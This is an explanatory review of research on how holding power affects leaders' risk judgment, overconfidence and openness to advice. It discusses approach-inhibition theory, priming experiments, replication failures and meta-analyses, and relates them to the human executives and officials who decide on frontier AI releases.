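# How holding power affects leaders' judgment of risk, and what this means for the people who steer frontier AI

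## What do power and risk judgment mean, and how could an effect of power be shown?

The psychology of power is the study of how control over other people's outcomes affects the person who has it. Social psychologists, management scholars and political scientists have asked whether such control makes people bolder, more confident, less attentive to others and worse at judging danger. Much of the current research stems from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), whose approach-inhibition theory holds that power directs people towards rewards and action, while a lack of power directs them towards threats and caution. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders “feel the power”?*, credits that work with shifting the field's focus towards the powerholder's own state of mind.

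The question matters in practice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of executives, directors and public officials decide how fast to build these systems and when to release them, and people who had no part in the decision would suffer much of the harm from a mistake. Do these decision-makers work under conditions in which power distorts judgment, and can anyone correct them if it does?

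### Power, status and feeling powerful

Most researchers define power as control over resources or outcomes that other people depend on. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, give the example of a manager who decides which employees join a high-profile project. She has power only over the employees who want a place on it. The resource can also be something unwelcome, such as a tedious task that she can assign or withhold. Her power shrinks if the employees can get what they want elsewhere. Subordinates can also have power over their supervisors, for example when a supervisor depends on a subordinate's technical expertise.

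Status is the respect or admiration that others give a person. It often accompanies power. For example, a firm may give a respected employee control of a budget, which may in turn earn her more respect. But an official whom nobody admires can still have the power to refuse a licence, and a celebrated scientist may have no say over what anyone else does.

Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, prefer to define power as the discretion and means to enforce one's will rather than as control over resources, partly because a charismatic leader can move followers without controlling anything they need. Tost replies that charm and argument produce influence, but that getting one's way with people who remain unpersuaded requires control over something they value. Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025), in *Redefining power in social psychology*, object that power also works by settling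 which issues come up for decision at all. Both objections widen the concept, but the narrower definition is enough for a person whose office lets him decide whether others run a risk.

The distinction between positional power and the sense of power causes more trouble for the research. Positional power comes with an office, a vote or ownership, whether or not its holder feels powerful. The sense of power is a person's feeling of being able to influence others. It can be a passing state brought on by a situation, or a lasting trait. In *Space for power*, Bertoni, Paladino and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work in which some people felt more powerful than others across situations. *It's All About Power*, which tests a German version of the standard questionnaire, reports that people's scores stayed highly stable over 6 and 12 weeks.

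Holding a powerful position and feeling powerful go together to some extent. Smith and Hofmann (2016), in *Power in everyday life*, sampled people's daily experiences (210 participants, according to the Times of San Diego, 2016). Position and feeling were strongly related, but each had its own effects on mood, thinking and relationships. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled nine studies with 2,404 people and found a correlation of 0.39 between position and feeling. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring it gives the share of variation the two quantities have in common, here about 15%. Many people in powerful positions evidently do not feel especially powerful, and Tost cites research on officeholders and others with real control who feel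 powerless.

Wei and Jiao also related both kinds of power to "approach behaviour", meaning action in pursuit of rewards and opportunities. After a statistical correction, the correlation was 0.093 for positional power (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.140) and 0.233 for the sense of power (0.186 to 0.279). If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true figure. Feeling powerful therefore seems to matter more than holding a powerful position. These correlations do not measure risk judgment, however. Approach behaviour includes risk-taking and corruption, but also innovation, speaking up and accepting advice. The intervals also describe averages, and correlations in individual settings vary far more. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations for the sense of power lie between −0.147 and 0.553.

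Findings about people who feel powerful therefore apply to officeholders only to the extent that holding office makes them feel powerful. Positional power could also distort leaders' judgment without changing how they feel, for instance if subordinates keep bad news from the person who sets their pay.

### Four parts of a risk judgment

Risk judgment means estimating how likely and how bad a harm is, and deciding whether the benefit justifies the risk. It can be divided into four parts: the estimated probability, the estimated size of the loss, the threshold for going ahead, and the readiness to revise any of these when new information arrives. Power could affect one part without affecting the others.

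Suppose a company's leader is considering a release. The release brings a gain of 10 units whether or not it later fails, and a failure would cause a loss of 200, counting everyone it harms. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected loss is 200 × *p*, which is less than the gain only if *p* is below 5%. If the true chance is 7%, the expected loss is 14, so the leader should not go ahead.

One leader reasons soundly but wrongly puts the chance at 3% instead of 7%. His expected loss is then 6, so the release looks like a clear gain and he proceeds. Another leader has the facts right, including the 7% chance, but counts only 100 of the loss because other people bear the rest. Her expected loss is 7, so she proceeds too.

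A leader could also have both numbers right and apply a looser rule, such as going ahead unless the expected loss is more than twice the gain. That rule raises the threshold from 5% to 10%, so he releases at 7%. Readiness to revise can be seen only over time. Suppose the leader who started at 3% hears from an adviser who puts the chance at 7%. If he moves a quarter of the way towards the adviser's estimate, he ends at 4% and still releases, and he would stop only if he moved more than halfway.

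An outsider sees the same release in every case, but the remedies differ. A better forecast would stop the leader who estimated 3%, but not the one who already believes the forecast and discounts the damage. The outcome is also weak evidence of how well a leader judged the risk. At a 7% chance of failure, 93 in 100 such releases go well on average, so a leader who misjudged the risk will usually seem to have been right.

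Psychologists have studied most of these parts under other names. Tost's list of variables that the psychology of power affects includes optimism, which bears on the probability estimate, and advice-taking, which bears on revision. It also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. This is close to how large a person judges the loss to be, but loss aversion usually concerns a person's own losses, while the leader in the example discounts other people's. The list also includes overconfidence, which covers several different errors, and risk-taking, which is the final choice. A participant who accepts a gamble may have misjudged the odds, given the loss too little weight or followed a looser rule, and we cannot tell which from the choice alone.

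### The problem of selection

Suppose researchers find that chief executives judge risks more boldly than their employees do. Power may have made the executives bolder, or bold people may be more likely to gain power, even if holding it does not change them. This selection problem arises throughout the study of power. Sturm and Antonakis illustrate it with corruption. If easily corrupted people seek office for personal gain, a study of officeholders will find corruption that power did not cause. They trace this concern to Plato, who wanted to keep people with such motives out of office.

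A modest imbalance in promotion can make leaders visibly bolder as a group than the managers they came from, even if nobody's character changes. Suppose a firm has 1,000 managers, 200 of them bold, and promotes 10% of the bold ones and 5% of the others. The new leadership consists of 20 bold people and 40 others, so a third of the leaders are bold, compared with a fifth of the original managers. Luck can widen the gap where firms promote on results, because the leaders will include managers who took large gambles and won, but not those who took the same gambles and lost.

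A reckless leader is equally dangerous to the people who bear the risk however he became reckless, but the cause matters for prevention. Term limits make sense if years of power change a person, but if boards and voters pick bold people from the start, such limits mostly replace one bold leader with another. Both processes may operate at once.

### What each kind of study can show

Experimenters deal with selection by random assignment. Because chance decides who receives power, the groups differ beforehand only by luck, and a reliable difference afterwards must come from something in the experiment. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* describes the usual methods: casting one participant as boss and another as employee for a task, asking people to write about a time when they had or lacked power, or having them unscramble sentences that contain words about power.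 Psychologists call methods that make participants feel powerful "power priming", and the writing task is the most familiar form.

These methods do not always produce the intended feeling. In one experiment from *The Source of Power Matters*, men in a military setting imagined a woman of lower or higher rank than themselves. Those who imagined holding the higher rank felt more powerful at that moment, by a standardised difference of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), meaning that the gap between the two group averages was a little under half the typical spread of individual scores. The averages were 2.9 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale, so even the higher-rank group reported rather little power. The men's general sense of power did not change. *Avoidant authority*, an experiment with military and non-military scenarios, assigned participants a higher or lower rank in each of eight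 situations, and the higher rank clearly raised perceived power in only four.

Another worry is that the method may reveal the experiment's purpose. Sturm and Antonakis describe a case in which one participant writes about having power over somebody, another writes about what he did yesterday, and both then face a decision about power. The first can guess what the experiment is about and may act as she thinks a powerful person would. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants change their answers because they guess what the experimenter expects. Random assignment does not remove this effect, because only one group gets the hint. Sturm and Antonakis acknowledge that the objection is weaker when the task has no obvious link to power.

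Experimenters can hide the purpose better. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, researchers mixed four questions about feeling powerful with 16 irrelevant ones. They had first tried the sentence-unscrambling task on 70 people and found no sign that it made them feel more powerful (the standardised difference was −0.10). With so few people, the confidence interval would run from roughly −0.6 to 0.4, so the result does not rule out a moderate effect, but it led them to replace the task with scenarios in which participants chose among applicants for a room in their flat. The paper links this choice of method to an entry on AsPredicted, a site where researchers preregister studies by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Replication, or repeating a study with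 new participants, guards against flukes that a single study cannot detect.

Sturm and Antonakis would rather give participants real power. In the dictator game, one randomly chosen player divides a sum of money between himself and others who have no say. Experimenters can vary how many people he affects and how much he can gain at their expense, and because each player sees only his own version, he has little basis for guessing what the study is testing. The game comes closer than a writing exercise to the situation of a leader who discounts other people's losses, but it is still short and involves small sums. Bettache and colleagues say that laboratory experiments provide crucial evidence about causes, but that brief, artificial experiences of power cannot capture long experience of it. An experiment lasting an afternoon would miss an effect that takes years of deference to develop, and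 an effect it did find might fade as a leader gets used to the office.

Comparisons of leaders with other people have the opposite strengths. They involve real power and real stakes, in decisions that may affect thousands of people, but nobody assigned the leaders to their positions at random. Researchers can adjust for age, education or measured personality, but traits they didn't measure may still explain both why leaders were promoted and why they take risks. Leaders also face different decisions, with different information and pay. A correlation between power and risk-taking in such a study could mean that power makes people bolder or that bolder people are more likely to gain power.

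Studying the same people before and after they take office removes part of this difficulty, because lifelong boldness cannot explain a change that came after the appointment. But other things change with the appointment too. Leaders are older, have more staff and face larger problems, and they may have won the post after a run of successes that would have raised their confidence anyway. A stronger design also follows similar candidates who narrowly missed the post, and measures both groups before and after. An election decided by a handful of votes assigns office almost at random, and the winner holds power for years, which a laboratory experiment cannot reproduce.

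## Does power make people take more risks?

On average, people with more power act slightly more boldly than people with less. It is less certain that gaining power makes a person take more risks. Experimenters who gave people power and then rewarded them according to their choices have found conflicting results, and psychologists disagree about how power would affect a cautious person.

### Two theories of power and boldness

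According to Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's approach-inhibition theory, powerful people have more rewards within reach and more freedom to act, while people without power face more threats, punishment and social constraint. The theory holds that rewards and freedom activate "approach", the pursuit of what one wants, and that threats and constraint activate "inhibition", watching for danger and holding back.

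These tendencies then change how a person feels, what she notices and how she thinks. A powerful person feels more positive emotion, pays more attention to rewards and relies more on quick, automatic judgments, so she acts with less restraint. A person without power feels worse, watches for threats and thinks more deliberately, so she acts with more restraint.

A minister who controls a large budget might have applicants courting her, colleagues praising her and few people able to overrule her. If the theory is right, she will notice what a new programme could achieve sooner than how it could fail, feel good about it, and approve it without working through the risks. She may therefore underestimate the chance of failure. Keltner and colleagues also predict that power makes people more likely to see others as means to their own ends. If so, she would give too little weight to other people's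 losses.

The theory does not predict boldness from everyone in high office, because some offices bring rivals, scrutiny and the threat of dismissal along with the rewards. Among the conditions that could change power's effects, Keltner and colleagues include how stable a person's power is and whether the person is accountable, meaning that they expect to have to justify their decisions to someone who can impose consequences.

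A rival theory is that power frees people to act on the traits and goals they already have. Most people hold back from some things they want to do because others might object or retaliate. Power weakens that restraint, so its effect depends on what each person already wanted. In the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, Tyler Sabey, a management researcher at Arizona State University, compares power to caffeine: "It enhances or ignites what would normally be there."

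The two theories overlap, since Keltner and colleagues also expect powerful people to behave more consistently, but they lead to different predictions about cautious people. Suppose half of a group is bold and would put 60% of their savings into stocks, while the other half is cautious and would put in 40%. If power pushes everyone towards approach, the figures might rise to 70% and 50%, raising the group's average from 50% to 60%. If power only magnifies existing tendencies, the bold might invest 70% and the cautious 30%. The average would stay at 50%, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would find no effect of power.

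Leaders, however, are not a random group split evenly between bold and cautious people. If three-quarters of them were already bold before gaining power, the same magnifying effect would raise their average from 55% to 60%. An experiment on randomly chosen people could therefore find no average effect even if power makes leaders bolder on average.

Some evidence fits the magnifying view. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* describes an earlier experiment in which people who generally felt powerful took more financial risks, but only after the experimenters had put them in a powerful position. Among people put in a powerless position, their usual sense of power made no difference. The paper also describes an experiment by Chen, Langner and Mendoza-Denton that is harder to reconcile with this view. They found that people behaved more in line with their own emotions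 and traits when their assigned power matched how powerful they usually felt. This was also true of people who had little power and were used to having little, so having power was not what led them to behave this way.

### Optimism about risk

Anderson and Galinsky (2006) proposed that feeling powerful makes people optimistic about risks, and that this optimism leads them to take more risks. They tested the idea in five studies, reported in *Power, optimism, and risk-taking*. The first two looked only at optimism. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and so were people whom the experimenters had primed with power.

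In the third study, the experimenters primed participants with the idea of power without their awareness, then measured their preferences for risk. They also presented the options as either gains or losses, since this wording can change people's willingness to gamble. Power and wording affected preferences independently. In the fourth study, participants primed with high power were more willing to have casual sex without a condom, and their more optimistic view of the danger accounted for the difference.

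In the fifth study, participants negotiated face to face. Negotiators who reveal what they want can help both sides find a better deal, but the other side may exploit the information. Participants who felt more powerful revealed more, partly because they were more optimistic about the negotiation. Anderson and Galinsky measured the sense of power in this study rather than assigning it, so some other trait could explain both why participants felt powerful and why they revealed more.

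Belief in one's own ability did not explain the link between power and risk-taking in these studies. The link was weaker when the powerful person felt responsible. This matters because some leaders see their office mainly as a duty to the people under them, and others see it mainly as an opportunity. A 2006 news release on Newswise applied the findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students. No task required them to decide how much danger other people should face on their behalf.

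If Anderson and Galinsky are right, power distorts people's estimates of how likely harm is. A later experiment suggests a different error. In *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, Polish researchers randomly assigned 388 working adults to three groups. The first group judged another person's work on a creative task and decided whether to reward it. The second learned that someone would later judge their own work and perhaps reward it. The control group saw the same material but neither judged anyone nor expected to be judged.

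Everyone then twice divided an imaginary 10,000 złoty between stocks and a bank account that paid no interest. They also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Their decisions affected how many reward points they received. The researchers had preregistered the experiment.

| Average result | With power | Control | Without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
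| Share put in stocks, first decision | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Share put in stocks, second decision | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| Riskier lotteries chosen, out of 10 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Perceived risk of the first investment (0 to 100) | 60 | 57 | 62 |

People with power were more optimistic in general and took more risks, but they did not see the investments or lotteries as less risky. The small differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. These participants seem to have accepted a risk they recognised, perhaps because they gave the possible loss less weight or because they expected things to go well for them anyway. A more accurate estimate of the risk would do little to change the decisions of a leader who reasoned this way.

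The same researchers also surveyed 328 people without giving anyone power. Those who generally felt powerful did see less risk, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.24. Seeing less risk may therefore be a lasting trait of people who feel powerful rather than an effect of temporary power.

A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers excluded 17 people for making inconsistent or plainly irrational lottery choices. The group sizes before and after show that 15 of them came from the group with power. Excluding people because of what they chose can undo the balance that random assignment created. If all 15 would have put nothing into stocks, the most unfavourable assumption, the powerful group's average in the first decision would be about 53% instead of 59%. That would nearly eliminate its lead over the control group but leave it well above the 40% average of the group without power.

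### Power that can be lost

Maner and colleagues (2007) found that power could make people more cautious if they strongly wanted power and stood to lose it. But Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011) found that people with insecure power took more risks than people with secure power, and they attributed the difference to stress.

These findings may be compatible if the effect of insecure power depends on what would make a leader lose his position. A chief executive whose board will dismiss him after any visible failure can protect himself by avoiding gambles. If the board will dismiss him unless results improve, a gamble may be his best chance of staying. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

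Opposite reactions of this kind could cancel out in an average. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021) point out in *The problem of demand effects in power studies* that several earlier experiments with real consequences found no overall effect of power on risk-taking. These experiments include the work of Maner and colleagues and two of the studies by Jordan and colleagues.

### Are the powerful bold, or the powerless cautious?

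Many experiments on power compare people who feel powerful with people who feel powerless, without a control group. If the powerful group takes more risks, such experiments can't show whether power made that group bolder or powerlessness made the other more timid.

In the Polish experiment, which did have a control group, having power increased risk-taking and lacking power reduced it. In the first investment decision, the powerful group put about 9 percentage points more into stocks than the control group, and the powerless group put about 10 points less. Without a control group, the whole 19-point gap could have been mistaken for the effect of having power.

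Comparing leaders with people who have just recalled a time when someone else had power over them roughly doubles the estimated effect of power on leaders' risk-taking. A new chief executive was probably a senior manager before her promotion and already had some power, so this comparison exaggerates the promotion's effect.

Control groups are also a problem, because "neutral" people can feel quite powerless. In a preliminary test, Khademi and colleagues asked 292 people to rate their feeling of power from 1 to 7. Those who wrote about a time when they had power over someone averaged 5.2, and those who wrote about a time when someone had power over them averaged 2.6. People who wrote about their last trip to the grocery store averaged 3.9, close to the middle.

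In another part of the test, one participant distributed lottery tickets among five others while a seventh watched. The observers were supposed to be neutral, but they averaged only 2.7, about the same as the people who depended on the distributor for tickets. Khademi and colleagues suggest that the observers may have felt excluded or disliked a distribution they could not change. A gap between distributors and observers therefore partly reflects the effect of powerlessness as well as power.

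### Did participants guess what the experimenters wanted?

Khademi and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether demand effects explain the link between power and risk. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 1,632 people. About half wrote about having or lacking power. The rest took part in the lottery-ticket game as either distributor or observer. The game's instructions never mentioned power, but distributors had some because they handed out tickets that each gave the recipient a 1-in-10 chance of winning a dollar. Distributors could not keep any tickets, so greed could not affect their choices.

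Half of the participants in each version then rated how powerful they felt. Psychologists ask this to check that their method has worked, but the question also reveals what the experiment is about.

Afterwards everyone completed three measures of risk-taking. The first was a computer game with ten balloons. Each pump earned a point but made the balloon more likely to burst, and a burst balloon lost all its points. Participants received a dollar per 100 points. Then they rated their willingness to take risks from 1 to 7, with no money at stake. Finally, they made a series of choices between a sure sum and a 50% chance of $7, and some participants received the result of one of their choices in cash.

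Power raised people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks by 0.17 points, or about 4%. If power had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With three measures, one such result is weak evidence. In the balloon game, power added 0.27 pumps to an average of 18.6. In the lottery task, it changed by about one cent the sum at which people gave up the gamble. Chance could easily produce either of these differences.

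To test whether participants knew what the researchers expected, Khademi and colleagues asked them at the end to pick the relationship under study from 18 options and state its direction, with a small bonus for choosing correctly. Among participants who played the ticket game and were not asked how powerful they felt, 7% identified the hypothesis. The share was 33% after the writing task alone and 46% when the question about feeling powerful followed it. When the researchers asked what the study was about without offering options, the shares were far lower, rising from 0.5% to 12%. The true level of awareness probably lies between the two sets of figures, because a list of options can prompt people to guess a hypothesis they hadn't thought of.

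Khademi and colleagues showed that the writing task lets many participants guess the hypothesis, but not that participants changed their answers to please the experimenter. The effect of power on self-rated risk-taking was about 1% in the least transparent version of the experiment and between 4% and 6% in the other three. Demand effects would produce this pattern, but the differences between versions were small enough to be chance.

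Their experiment does not rule out a small effect of power on paid choices. The 95% confidence intervals include an average increase of up to about 0.12 of the typical spread of individual scores on either paid task. Self-rated risk-taking rose by about 0.10 on the same scale, so power could have an equally small effect on all three measures. The results therefore don't show that power changes only what people say about themselves.

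The intervals do rule out effects as large as those in the Polish experiment, where the gap between people with power and the control group was about 0.34 of the typical spread for stocks and 0.57 for lotteries. The Polish participants judged someone's work, which may be closer to what a boss does than just handing out tickets, as the American distributors did. The uneven exclusions may also have inflated the Polish result. Khademi and colleagues had more than four times as many participants and excluded no one else from the balloon game after the initial checks. Their experiment therefore deserves more weight on the average effect, though a ticket game lasting a few minutes is a poor model of holding office.

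### Does power priming work at all?

The doubts about priming extend beyond studies of risk. Khademi and colleagues cite a review of 399 experiments, conducted up to 2015, on the effects of power, in which 54% of the methods for creating power were priming. If priming is unreliable, much of the experimental evidence on power is weaker than it looks.

The best-known failure to replicate concerns "power posing", standing or sitting in an open, expansive posture to feel powerful. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported in 2010 that holding such a pose for a few minutes increased risk-taking and testosterone. Cuddy's talk on the subject drew more than 30 million views. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the study in 2015 with a larger sample and found that people in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but took no more risks and showed no hormonal change.

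Garrison and Schmeichel describe another attempt in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They and a colleague had participants hold an expansive or contracted posture for two minutes, looking straight ahead or at the floor, and then offered them a small gamble. Their preregistered sample was large enough to detect effects half the size of the original ones. The expansive pose did not increase risk-taking, and people who held it felt slightly less powerful than the others.

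These failures count against the claim that a posture can make people bolder. They are weaker evidence about power itself, because spreading your arms doesn't give you control over anything other people need.

The writing task has also had failed replications. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested an earlier finding that recalling an experience of power improves people's performance at golf and darts. The original effects were large, at 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations. Across their own studies of motor skill, with 603 participants, Cusack and colleagues found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero.

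Their first experiment suggests one reason the method may fail. Independent raters saw far more power in the essays about having power than in the control essays about an ordinary encounter. But when the writers rated how much in charge they had felt, the two groups gave similar answers, 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5. People can evidently feel in charge in everyday situations where they look powerless to others.

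Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, who use the method themselves, defend it in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power* (2017). They argue that recalling an experience of power makes people feel powerful only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to find an example may conclude that he is not powerful. The priming would then fail or backfire, and experiments on people with little experience of power would fail to replicate.

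Lammers and colleagues ran four online experiments on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour. In the first, with 97 people, recalling an experience of power raised confidence by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale among those who found recall especially easy, and had no effect among those who found it relatively hard. In the third, participants rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Recalling power raised the rating by 1.3 points when recall was easy and tended to lower it when recall was hard. In the fourth, the researchers varied the difficulty themselves by asking for either two or eight examples.

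If Lammers and colleagues are right, the method might work better on executives, who have plenty of such memories, than on online workers. But in their second and third experiments, priming had no detectable effect on people who found recall of average difficulty. In the first, "relatively hard" corresponded to a score of about 5 on a scale where 7 meant very easy. If priming stops working at that level, it works only under narrow conditions. They also measured ease after the outcome in every experiment, so in the first three, participants' answers could have affected their impression of how easy the task had been. None of the four experiments measured risk-taking in Anderson and Galinsky's sense.

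### What the pooled studies show

The largest meta-analysis on this subject, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Sabey, combines the results of 813 separate samples, with 1,712 effects and 269,534 participants in all. The results support the theory's predictions for feeling, attention, thought and behaviour. The links between power and approach were stronger than those between lack of power and inhibition.

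Power increases attention to rewards more than it decreases attention to threats, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's summary of the work. Powerful people may therefore be more likely to overrate a decision's potential gains than to overlook its risks. That would fit the results from the Polish participants, who took larger risks but did not perceive less danger.

Sabey and his colleagues also studied how power leads to bolder behaviour. People with more power reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, and less fear, nervousness and distress. In their analysis, these feelings accounted for more of the link between power and behaviour than attention or thought did, so a better briefing may not be enough to restrain a powerful person who feels elated. But it is hard to tell from such data which came first, because a good mood can also make people feel powerful. When it does,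 an analysis that treats power as the cause will attribute some of the mood's effect to power.

Wei and Jiao pooled fewer studies but give a clearer idea of how large the effect is. Of their 261 effects, 193 concerned approach behaviour and came from samples totalling 48,551 people. The average correlation between power and approach behaviour was 0.17, or 0.20 after correcting for imprecise measurement.

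A correlation of 0.20 means that differences in power account for about 4% of the variation in approach behaviour. If power and boldness were unrelated, the more powerful of two randomly chosen people would also be the bolder in 50% of pairs. With the corrected correlation, this would be true of about 57% of pairs, assuming both qualities are normally distributed. For positional power alone, such as a job title, the figure would be 53%, barely better than chance.

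In Wei and Jiao's analysis, the sense of power and positional power together explain only a small part of the variation in approach behaviour, or how boldly people act. They attribute 89% of that small part to the sense of power and 11% to positional power.

The comparison is also complicated by differences in how the two kinds of power were measured. In *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, an earlier version of the same analysis, Wei and Jiao (2024) counted rank and executive power as positional power, and questionnaires, role-playing and the recall task as sense of power. When people rate both their own power and their own behaviour, a tendency to describe themselves favourably can raise both ratings. Priming adds the risk of demand effects, in which participants act as they think the researchers expect. Sense of power may therefore show the stronger link partly because of how researchers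 study it.

The pooled studies cover 41 kinds of approach behaviour. Power correlated at 0.21 with the behaviours Wei and Jiao class as positive, such as innovation and speaking up, and at 0.19 with those they class as negative, such as dishonesty and aggression. We would expect such similar correlations if power magnified good and bad tendencies alike, but they are also consistent with approach-inhibition theory.

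Wei and Jiao's results also varied greatly between settings, and culture may explain some of this. The link between sense of power and approach behaviour was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. They estimate that the correlation would be roughly 0.16 higher in China than in the United States, although the countries differ in many other ways that could matter.

Wei and Jiao checked whether missing studies could have distorted their averages. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so a pool of published studies can exaggerate an effect. They included dissertations, looked for gaps in the spread of results, and calculated how many unseen studies with no effect it would take to overturn the finding. For approach behaviour, it would take 8,620, far above the usual benchmark. That calculation addresses whether any relationship exists, but does not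 show how much smaller than 0.20 the relationship might be if every study had been published.

### What pooling cannot repair

Combining studies reduces the influence of chance, but it does not remove errors that the studies share. A hundred surveys comparing managers with their staff would give a very precise correlation and still not show that management made anyone bold, because bold people may be more likely to become managers. Experiments can also share errors. If participants in most of them guess the purpose and play along, this affects the average result. And if most experiments compare the powerful with the powerless, the average difference partly reflects the timidity of the powerless.

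A pooled figure for approach behaviour is also a poor measure of risk-taking, because it counts a manager who suggests an improvement alongside one who risks the company on an acquisition. The few experiments that isolate risky choices and attach rewards to them are more informative about risk than the average of hundreds of studies that do not, but their results conflict.

Taking more risks is sometimes the better choice. In the lottery task that Khademi and colleagues used, a 50% chance of $7 was worth $3.50 on average, but the typical participant would trade it for a certain payment of about $2.64. If power had made such participants slightly bolder, they would have earned more money over many rounds, and they alone bore the losses. When a decision endangers other people, whether boldness improves it depends on how accurately the powerful person judges the danger and whether he listens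 to those who judge it differently.

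## Does power make people too sure of themselves and less open to advice?

Feeling powerful seems to make people surer of their own estimates and slower to change them when someone else disagrees. Two research teams found this in experiments where the powerful people knew no more than anyone else. But the effect was small in one team's experiments and very large in the other's, and both relied on power priming, so the effect's true size is uncertain.

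### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation means rating one's own ability or performance too high. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high against others. Overprecision means being too certain that one's estimates are right.

A single quiz can measure all three kinds of overconfidence. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Narcissistic Leaders Are Prone to Overconfidence*, participants answered 15 difficult general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, then estimated how many questions they and the other participants had got right. Suppose a participant gets 9 right, which is also the average. If she thinks she got 12, she overestimates her performance. If she thinks she beat most of the others, she overplaces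 herself. If her confidence averages 85% although only 60% of her answers are right, she is overprecise.

People with more narcissistic personalities were more overconfident on the different measures, so selection could explain some of the overconfidence among leaders.

Overprecision is the form of overconfidence that matters most for rare and severe harms. In the release example, going ahead makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 5%. Suppose a leader's analysis puts the chance at 2%, but it would be 20% if the analysis has missed something important. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it has, her overall estimate should be 5.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%), and she should hold back. If she is 99% sure of her analysis, her estimate is about 2.2% and she goes ahead. Her certainty alone changes the decision, even if she accurately judges her own talents and how she compares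 with others.

Experience corrects overconfidence slowly. If a leader believes that each release has a 2% chance of failing and the true figure is 10%, there is still a 35% chance that ten releases in a row will go well. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, is hard to learn from rare events.

### Illusory control

A leader may also underestimate a danger because she expects she can stop it. Illusory control is the belief that one can influence outcomes beyond one's reach. *Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues, 2009) tested whether power produces this belief. In the paper's best-known task, participants could win money by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. The odds were the same either way, but people who had recalled an experience of power were more likely to choose to roll.

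This choice is only weak evidence of a false belief. Participants lost nothing by rolling the die, and approach-inhibition theory predicts that powerful people will prefer to act whether or not they think it helps. Another of the experiments made participants managers or subordinates instead of giving them the writing task. The managers also felt more control over things they could not affect, which accounted for their greater optimism.

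Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues ran a further experiment to rule out good mood as the explanation. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Sabey and colleagues, in which feelings explained more of the link between power and bold behaviour than thoughts did. Perceived control may matter more for optimism than for behaviour in general.

The error could be large in a risk judgment. Suppose a company's new product has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault, and the chief executive believes she could contain 80% of such faults before they did any harm. She would put the chance of harm at 2%. If she could really contain only 30% of them, the chance would be 7%. She could make this mistake even with an accurate engineering report.

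### Overconfident decisions

In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making*, Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012) ran five experiments and found that power led people to make overconfident decisions and lose money. In three of the experiments, participants recalled experiences of power. Another measured people's power at work, and the last assigned them to high- or low-power roles.

In one task, participants could bet on their ability to answer extremely difficult questions they had not yet seen. People with power were more inclined to bet, although they were unlikely to win. Fast and colleagues list overprecision among the paper's keywords, but a bet on unseen questions concerns how much a person thinks she knows, which is closer to overestimation. The bet also reflects her taste for gambling. A participant who judged her chances accurately might still bet, much as the Polish participants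 with power took investment risks that they recognised.

The effect disappeared when people with power at work were not thinking about that power, and when the experimenters made powerful people feel incompetent in the area where they had power. Fast and colleagues conclude that a powerful position makes people overconfident only when it makes them feel powerful. If so, an executive who feels she doesn't understand a technical question may be less likely to be overconfident than one whose past success has convinced her that she does.

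A more recent paper, *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, offers weaker support. Robert Körner, Astrid Schütz and Lars-Eric Petersen ran three preregistered studies with 607 people in all, mainly to test whether power strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. This is people's tendency to think they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they have to explain it.

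In the first study, 163 people, nearly all of them students, imagined either choosing a new flatmate or badly needing a room. They rated their understanding of various things from 1 to 7, explained three of them in writing and rated themselves again. Some explained devices such as a sewing machine, and others everyday procedures such as cooking pasta. For devices, self-ratings fell by 0.5 points among people who imagined choosing a flatmate and by 0.2 points among those who imagined needing a room. The difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers left out participants who reported little effort, as they had planned. In the second study, 202 people imagined either running a student consultancy or needing a job there. The scenario had a very large effect on how powerful they felt but no detectable effect on how much they overestimated their understanding.

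Only the first study provides evidence that power increased general overconfidence. In that study, five judges also rated the participants' written explanations. Among participants who explained everyday procedures, those with power had rated their own knowledge 0.55 points higher than the judges did, compared with 0.04 points for those without power. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

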